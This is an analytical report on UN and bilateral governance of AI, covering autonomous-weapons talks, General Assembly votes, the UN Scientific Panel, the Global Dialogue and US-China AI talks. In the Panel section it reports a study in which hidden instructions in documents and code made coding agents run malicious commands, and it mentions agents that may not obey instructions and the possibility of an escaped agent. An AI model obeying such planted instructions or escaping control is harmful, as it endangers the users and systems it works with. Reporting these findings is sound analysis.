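
| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
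| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Each time the majority weakened the text, it still needed Russia's agreement to the next version, so its earlier concessions guaranteed nothing. A country willing to end the talks without a decision had more bargaining power than countries that badly wanted one.

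The parties now have two years to draw up an instrument, but they left open whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners said states had again put off the problem.

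The opponents did not get quite everything they wanted. Washington had favoured guidelines, but the parties left open the option of a binding text and set a deadline of 2028. They must still adopt the result by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it at the end.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move the talks out of the CCW. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a full ban, which they completed the next year. Another group of states banned cluster munitions in 2008. Members of the mine treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to withdraw because they feared an attack by Russia, which borders all five and had kept its mines. If the main military powers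 stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members could face the same pressure to withdraw.

### What the General Assembly has done about military AI

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, so supporters of rules have used the Assembly to show how many governments agree with them. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. In May 2025 it held two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. According to Bruun and colleagues, many delegates welcomed the chance to discuss issues that the Geneva talks tend to leave out, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most still considered the CCW the best forum, because the countries with the most advanced weapons take part in it.

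The General Assembly has treated military AI as a wider subject, separate from autonomous weapons. Military AI includes software that recommends targets, plans operations or analyses intelligence, even when a human fires the weapon. For example, American forces used the Maven system to help choose targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

This work began outside the UN. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague, produced a voluntary call to action that the United States and China both endorsed. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries accepted a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support from the leading powers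 fell as the texts became more specific. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that even in forums where companies and campaigners take part, governments control the agenda, the negotiation and what happens to the commitments afterwards. The REAIM summits fit that account, since the two leading AI states could stop signing without penalty.

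The Netherlands and South Korea then took military AI to the General Assembly, which in 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on it. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request on autonomous weapons, which suggests that many had not yet worked out a position. In the resulting report, Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI.

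The Assembly voted on three related resolutions on 1 December 2025, and the United Nations reported the results in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
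| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France |

The United States had voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI a year earlier. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the U.S. delegation explained its change on the military AI resolution by warning against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The resolution mainly arranged a three-day meeting, and American diplomats were objecting to what such meetings might lead to.

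In its resolution on nuclear command systems, the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control over those systems, including any that use AI. The United States, Britain and France all voted against it, even though they had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had also affirmed that policy jointly with China when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. As with the Pentagon's directive, the three countries were more willing to state the policy themselves than to accept it as a demand from the Assembly.

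UN members met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that delegates considered measures ranging from information exchanges to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding, and the delegates agreed on little except to keep talking. They could still tell one another how armies use AI, but the United States, which has the most advanced systems, was not there to contribute or hear their concerns.

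### Do norms without penalties matter?

Sceptics can make a strong case that the cyber norms are shallow by the measure Downs and colleagues used, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Russia attacked power and communications networks after endorsing the norms. China appears to have prepared to do the same, and the United States seems to have used similar methods in Venezuela. Governments did punish some of these operations. In 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on the Russian military unit it held responsible for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. But the EU had its own reasons to oppose Russia and did not need a UN norm to act.

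The opposing view is that norms work more slowly, by giving governments a shared vocabulary. Before 2015, a government that accused another of attacking its power grid had to explain why this was wrong in peacetime. Now it can cite a standard that the accused has accepted. When the European Union blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, it said the conduct was contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services in 2022, the White House cited the norm on critical infrastructure, and Albania broke off relations with Iran.

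Such accusations are evidence that governments find the norms useful, but not that attackers hold back. Nobody can count the attacks that the norms prevented, and some governments may have decided against operations that would have been awkward to defend. Still, the known operations were among the most serious, and they came from the states whose restraint matters most. The norms have probably had more effect on how governments respond to attacks than on whether major powers launch them.

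Voluntary rules can also become law. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration of principles for outer space, including a rule that no state may claim territory there. Its main principles went into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined. Diplomats could negotiate the treaty quickly because they had already agreed on much of the wording.

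The two superpowers had supported those principles from the start, and each feared what the other might do in space without them. The talks on autonomous weapons have given diplomats some similar material, including a definition, a two-part structure for the rules and a phrase about human control that most states accept. If a disaster or a change of government led Washington and Moscow to want limits, negotiators could use that work at once. For now, both governments are using the talks to keep the wording weak, and any text they weaken by 2028 could become the starting point for later law.

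## What has the UN built for AI, and what has it achieved?

UN members have moved faster and disagreed less on civilian AI than on weapons. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI without a vote. The last created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which both began work in 2026. Neither body has the authority to impose requirements on governments or to deal with military AI.

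### From two resolutions to two new bodies

In March 2024 the United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which urged states to make AI systems safe and to share their benefits. China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. In July China proposed a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors. The two rivals could easily support each other's resolutions because neither was binding, covered military uses or limited what a company could build.

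Guterres had meanwhile appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies and universities. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's September 2024 report, recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, among other steps. The body considered a new international agency for AI but did not recommend one at that stage.

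Three days later, governments took up two of these ideas, promising to create a panel and a dialogue. The promise was part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on internet access, data and AI within a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Governments spent most of the next year negotiating the details. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The dialogue would meet once a year instead of twice, and only in 2026 and 2027.

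| Date | What the Assembly decided | Vote | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | None | Nobody |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on AI capacity | None | Nobody |
| September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | None on the Pact; 143 to 7 against considering a Russian amendment | Russia, Iran, North Korea and four others |
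| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | None | Nobody |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Scientific Panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | United States and Paraguay |

The United States did not demand a vote on resolution 79/325, though it could have. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Less than six months later, under the same US president, it forced a vote on the Panel's membership. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American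 support for the summits on military AI had faded in a similar way.

Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. More than 70 members did not vote at all.

### The Security Council's debates

Britain convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the members, and Guterres supported creating a new UN body for AI. Russia's delegate doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss the subject. The United States convened another meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025, but none of the three led to a resolution.

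The heads of leading AI companies addressed the Council in September 2026, and Guterres presented his own requests there in November. These meetings let governments hear the same warnings from the same people, and they oblige rival states to state their positions in public. But governments can take part without accepting any new duty.

The Security Council can discuss any threat to peace, including those involving military AI, whereas Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. But the Council has no scientific body of its own for AI, and the Panel's mandate bars it from assessing military systems for the Council.

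### How the Scientific Panel works

*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports more than 2,600 candidates for the Panel's 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates, Guterres proposed a list, and the Assembly voted on it as a whole. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and include a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

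The Panel's members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Their job is to review existing research and publish an annual report, with shorter briefs on particular subjects in between. The Panel does not test AI systems itself and cannot make a company hand over data.

Governments disagreed over how much influence they should have on the Panel. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, describes negotiations in which he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies from influencing the Panel, although four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Governments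 could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they left the Panel to write its own.

The AI Panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six to seven years. Governments help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary line by line. This gives them a stake in the conclusions but also many chances to weaken the wording. The AI Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after about six weeks of writing. It could not have kept up with the technology under the IPCC's procedures, but no government has endorsed its report.

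The Panel also makes no policy recommendations. When the Panel presented its report, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

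Another reporter pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the problem with little result. Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences. He gave the arguments over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

This rule is sensible for a panel that needs the cooperation of rivals. If its members recommended a pause in frontier AI development, each government might suspect them of favouring the other. But the rule has not won American support, and the United States voted against the Panel before it had written anything. The rule is also hard to follow. The Panel's report describes AI agents as a change that "demands action", and calls a UN platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

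### What the Panel found

The report's main theme is an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A Danish study found almost no effect. If a government waits for economists to settle the matter, many young people may already have missed the start of a career.

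The Panel's most useful findings for rival states are about who can check a developer's work. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some developers have held back models that exceeded their risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Some promising methods, such as looking inside a model for signs that it is being dishonest, require access that outside evaluators seldom have. If the US government cannot be sure what an American company found in its own tests, it can hardly reassure China about the results.

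AI agents add to this problem. The Panel reports that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Agents are also easy to hijack. In one study, attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents and code the agents would read. If a criminal group used this method to turn an American company's agent against a Chinese hospital, Beijing would find it even harder to tell who was responsible.

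Much of the report is about countries that develop little AI themselves. Companies including ASML in chip-making machines, TSMC in advanced chip production and NVIDIA in chip design each hold at least 80% of the world market at their stage of the supply chain. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Models also work badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such failures help explain why many governments see AI mainly as a development issue.

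The Panel says that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the size of the danger remains poorly understood. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and finds little evidence about which of them work. It also considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate wherever military matters are involved, so it cannot assess some of the uses of AI that rival governments most fear from each other.

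Little of this was new to specialists. The Panel's report draws repeatedly on the *International AI Safety Report*, another expert review led by Bengio, and includes no figures from after May 2026. Its contribution is the range of people who accepted the findings. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that the report contains the minimum the members could agree on. Experts from the United States, China and Russia broadly agreed to a text stating that nobody can guarantee AI agents will obey instructions. An American or Chinese official who wants to raise that danger with the other side can now cite a source that neither government wrote.

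### Can rivals trust the Panel's independence?

A week after the Panel's preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown itself to be independent, because outsiders had no means of judging (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They did not allege that anyone had captured the Panel. One of the five, Dignum, had served on the advisory body that proposed it.

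The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The report contained no declarations of members' interests and did not explain how members chose their topics or settled disagreements. Tucker and colleagues suspected that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe reflected the research interests of prominent members. They also noted that the Panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them.

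The Panel's members address part of this criticism in the report. They state that they had full discretion over its content, which suggests governments did not edit it as they edit IPCC summaries. The staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on matters of substance. Ressa's account of how the members reached agreement is less reassuring. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the members built "toward the center". Readers still cannot tell what the members disagreed about, or whether the Chinese and American experts were on opposite sides.

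Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its methods, records of its discussions, members' interests and any dissenting views. They also want pooled funding and a clear separation from the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat and has its own policy aims. Oweke recalls that member states had not wanted to give that office the job. Britain had already asked in February for the Panel to publish its working procedures.

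Most of these changes would take little effort, and they matter more for this Panel than for one whose readers trust each other. A government that dislikes a finding will look for a reason to dismiss it. Beijing could point to the four members who work for American technology companies, and Western governments could point to the Russian expert's alleged links with a state bank. Full declarations would let other countries judge whether such attacks had merit, though they would not prevent them.

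### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the total above 4,200, from more than 170 countries. By either count, the gathering was much wider than the G7 or the earlier AI summits.

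The United States took part despite its vote in February, but it sent a senior adviser from the White House science office instead of a minister. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions in six months of consultation. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first. The government of a country with few chips and engineers may reasonably care more about getting them than about the safety of models built abroad. A large attendance in Geneva is therefore weak evidence of pressure on the leading powers to hold back.

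In their summary, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development, but countries need to weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gain access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
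- Governments should protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of these points limits what a company may build or requires a government to tell others about a dangerous system. Even the language on human rights hides a division between governments. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, compares the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay said AI governance should rest on human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 (the main bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's.

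The same scholars found that the statements contained very little about a forum to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The ban on military subjects partly explains this. But most frontier AI is civilian, and one of the Dialogue's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Delegates could have discussed common tests for civilian systems, or how one country should warn another about an escaped agent, without raising military subjects.

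The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It is their own account of the discussion and does not commit governments to anything. They acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of holding consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue its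 legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator. The protection of children stood out among the themes of the first session and looks like one of the easier subjects for agreement, but agreement on it would do little to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

The May session is also the last one the General Assembly has authorised, although the Panel's members serve until 2029. If the Assembly does not renew the Dialogue, the Panel will lose the meeting at which it is supposed to present its findings. A majority could renew the Dialogue over American objections.

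### Money and leadership

The UN is taking on this work while short of cash. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion in dues for its regular budget. An old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent money to members, even money they had never paid. On 30 June 2026, the Assembly agreed to a trial under which the UN returns only money it holds. Guterres, who had sought the change for almost a decade, described the old system as Kafkaesque.

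The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are also the UN's two largest contributors, assigned 22% and 20% of its regular budget. Either could seriously damage the UN's work by paying late, without having to win a vote. The Panel has avoided some of this pressure by relying on voluntary donors, but it acknowledges in its report that it could not have done its job without them. Oweke adds that UN bodies with overlapping AI responsibilities compete for a shrinking pool of donations and lobby governments to expand their own mandates at one another's expense.

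An annual review of published research is cheap enough to run on donations, but a UN team that tested frontier models itself would need computing power, highly paid specialists and reliable long-term funding.

Guterres has been the main advocate of a UN role in AI, and his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will take office four months before the second Dialogue. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States and China can each veto a candidate, which favours someone both can tolerate. Such a person might find it easier to bring them together, but would have less reason to start by challenging either over AI.

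### Have states done anything differently?

There is no good evidence so far that the Panel or the Dialogue has changed what any government does about frontier AI. The UN played no part in the most dramatic government intervention of the summer. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to make Anthropic disable two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It lifted the order after 18 days, the night before the Panel presented its report. Countries that had joined an American-led partnership on technology supply chains then sought reassurance from Washington about their future access.

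Other decisions that year also had national or bilateral causes. The American executive order on early access to models came a month before the Panel's report. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel at a bilateral summit. An EU official warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom on regulation, but that summer the EU postponed its own rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

It would be unfair to expect much yet, since the Panel's members took up their posts only ten months ago. The climate panel began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. The ozone negotiations took two years to move from a promise of joint research to limits on production. The UN's work on AI so far resembles that early promise of research, and many such promises lead to no further agreement.

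The new bodies have given delegates from countries left out of the G7 and other small groups a place to speak and a scientific report they did not have to pay for. Their influence is less clear. Participants at an event held alongside the Dialogue concluded that international AI forums had created places to exchange views but had not shown how those views affect the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative.

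Specialists who met at the Brookings Institution after the summer's summits doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model that anyone can download. May 2027 will be a better test than the first Dialogue, because governments will have to agree on a text. If they adopted a common definition of a serious AI incident, observers could later see which governments reported one.

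## What do the United States, China and other states want, and where do they negotiate instead?

The governments that must agree on a text in May 2027 want different things from the UN. The United States wants it to do very little about AI, while China calls it the main place to make rules. Each has formed its own group, and in September 2026 the two countries agreed to warn each other directly about AI incidents.

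### The American position

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. At a summit in New Delhi the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

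Kratsios argued in New Delhi that policies based on speculative risks would protect today's largest companies from competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that central control in the name of safety could serve tyrants. The point about competition has some merit, since a large company can afford a licensing process that might put a small one out of business. But it applies equally to national licences, and hardly at all to a shared definition of an AI incident.

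American officials also worry about who else would write the rules. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a goal. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* quotes the plan's criticism of "burdensome regulations" and of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Washington would rather spread its standards through exports. A country that builds its public services on American chips and models will probably adopt American technical standards too, without any negotiation at the UN.

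The administration has left some room for cooperation. In early June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said it was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov reports that he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how to do so. A month later the administration sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue. American officials object most strongly to a body with general authority over AI, so they are more likely to accept a narrow request, such as exchanging warnings about attacks on power grids, than a broad framework.

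### The Chinese position

Chinese officials say almost the opposite. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Ambassador Jia Guide urged governments to "uphold the role of the UN as the main channel" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). He also defended "digital sovereignty", which he defined as each country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This principle appeals to governments that resent American pressure and helps Chinese companies sell to them.

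At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls on advanced chips. China wants countries to adopt norms by consensus, which would give the United States much less influence than its share of the technology does. CSIS concludes that the Chinese leadership sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and win goodwill while Washington withdraws. This is an outsider's interpretation of Chinese motives, but it fits China's public conduct. China has also given up little by supporting the UN so far, because no UN text on civilian AI limits what a Chinese company may build.

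China praises the UN but has also been founding a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that President Trump skipped. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. WAICO will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

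The two policies are compatible if governments discuss rules at the UN and use WAICO for training, computing power and joint projects. They would conflict if WAICO began to set standards, because China would then be hosting a smaller rival to the UN, which it calls the main channel. At the conference where the 29 countries signed, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance. WAICO may therefore become involved in rule-making before long.

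### The European Union, the Group of 77 and Russia

The European Union supports the UN's work but asks for few binding commitments. Its Geneva statement, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called for AI governance based on independent science and said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information quickly across borders. It did not propose a treaty. The EU would judge the Dialogue by how much clarity it brought and whether participants showed they were willing to keep working together. The EU has more power at home, where any company that wants to sell AI in its 27 member states must follow EU law.

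The Group of 77 mainly wants a fairer share of AI technology. Speaking for the group and China in September 2025, Iraq asked for meaningful steps to reduce the gaps in AI infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. The group's 134 members hold more than two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly, enough to pass any resolution if they all voted together. They are less united over hardware. Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, for example, have joined an American-led group on technology supply chains.

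Russia has much less AI computing power than the United States or China and has resisted binding rules on military AI. But in July 2025 it joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, in a statement supporting a central role for the UN. Russia seems comfortable with UN talks on AI as long as they can't be used to restrict its forces.

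### Do states back the forums where they have most influence?

Most of these positions fit the rule that states prefer the forum where they have the most influence. The Group of 77 favours the Assembly, where it has a majority. China would host WAICO, and Russia has the most influence where decisions require consensus. The United States leads groups whose members depend on its technology.

The rule does not explain why American policy changed, because the United States led the field and had one vote in the Assembly both before and after the change. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it endorsed AI principles drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The next year it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden it signed an international declaration on AI safety in 2023 and proposed the Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024. In 2025 it turned against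 such efforts. American officials had come to believe that common rules would slow their country down and help China.

Smaller states often join several forums. El Salvador joined the American supply-chain group in late June 2026 and co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue less than two weeks later. The EU joined the same group and then praised the Dialogue in Geneva. Influence therefore better explains which forums the great powers resist than which ones other countries join. Joining is easy for now because these forums require little of their members.

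### Pax Silica, the summits and the safety institutes

The US State Department launched the supply-chain group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI hardware and rare earths, the metals used in many electronic parts. Tanner and colleagues report that ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica therefore has the support of both the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chip-making machines, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips.

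Its declaration is not binding, but the US State Department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects to support it. The projects would build a system that records where chips and minerals come from so that they clear customs faster, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In June the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth, and none of these measures restrains frontier AI.

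Pax Silica could still affect a future agreement, because countries that control the supply of chips can penalise a violator without a vote in the Security Council. China has reason to fear the same power. When a reporter in Beijing asked on 16 November 2026 about an AI supply-chain deal that the United States had signed with nine countries, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). This resembles the security dilemma, because the members may only want a reliable supply of chips, but Beijing sees a group that could cut off China's supply.

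A series of AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration but the United States refused. The summits have also moved away from the subject of AI risks. By the New Delhi meeting a year later, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "impact", a change Kratsios welcomed as "clearly a positive development".

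The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has also given less attention to its own AI scheme. In 2023 it set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which later added a framework for companies to report voluntarily how they manage risks. Officials updated this framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted in Évian in June. They invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch, discussed sharing information about incidents, and made detailed commitments on protecting children.

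Government testers have done more technical work. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU founded an international network of AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests of AI models. The United States joined, but China did not. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release, and no UN body has such access.

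The network's findings could reassure American allies about American models, but China does not help produce those findings. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative in Geneva and invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. If the two efforts stay separate, American and Chinese testers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and neither government would have much reason to accept the conclusions of the other country's testers.

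### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Washington called them "candid and constructive" and Beijing "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates treated American concern about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

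According to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, the two governments agreed that August to hold a second round. That round never took place. The one concrete result of this period was Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons. More than two years after the first talks, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that there had been no official AI dialogue since, although Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start one.

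The new dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. The two countries' teams discussed AI during economic talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at those meetings. After the summit, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China confirmed the agreement, and the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

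Each leader still wanted something the other was unlikely to give. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In practice that would mean fewer export controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

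The two governments described their agreement differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not mention such an exchange.

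Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives a more detailed Chinese view. It cites a person involved in the negotiations and lists three subjects for the next round:

- what counts as a major AI risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if it does not
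- how to include more countries' views in the discussion

The two governments scheduled the next round for November, but it is unclear whether that round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Before Trump's visit to Shenzhen, Bessent had said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue, so officials may count talks on that trip as the November round.

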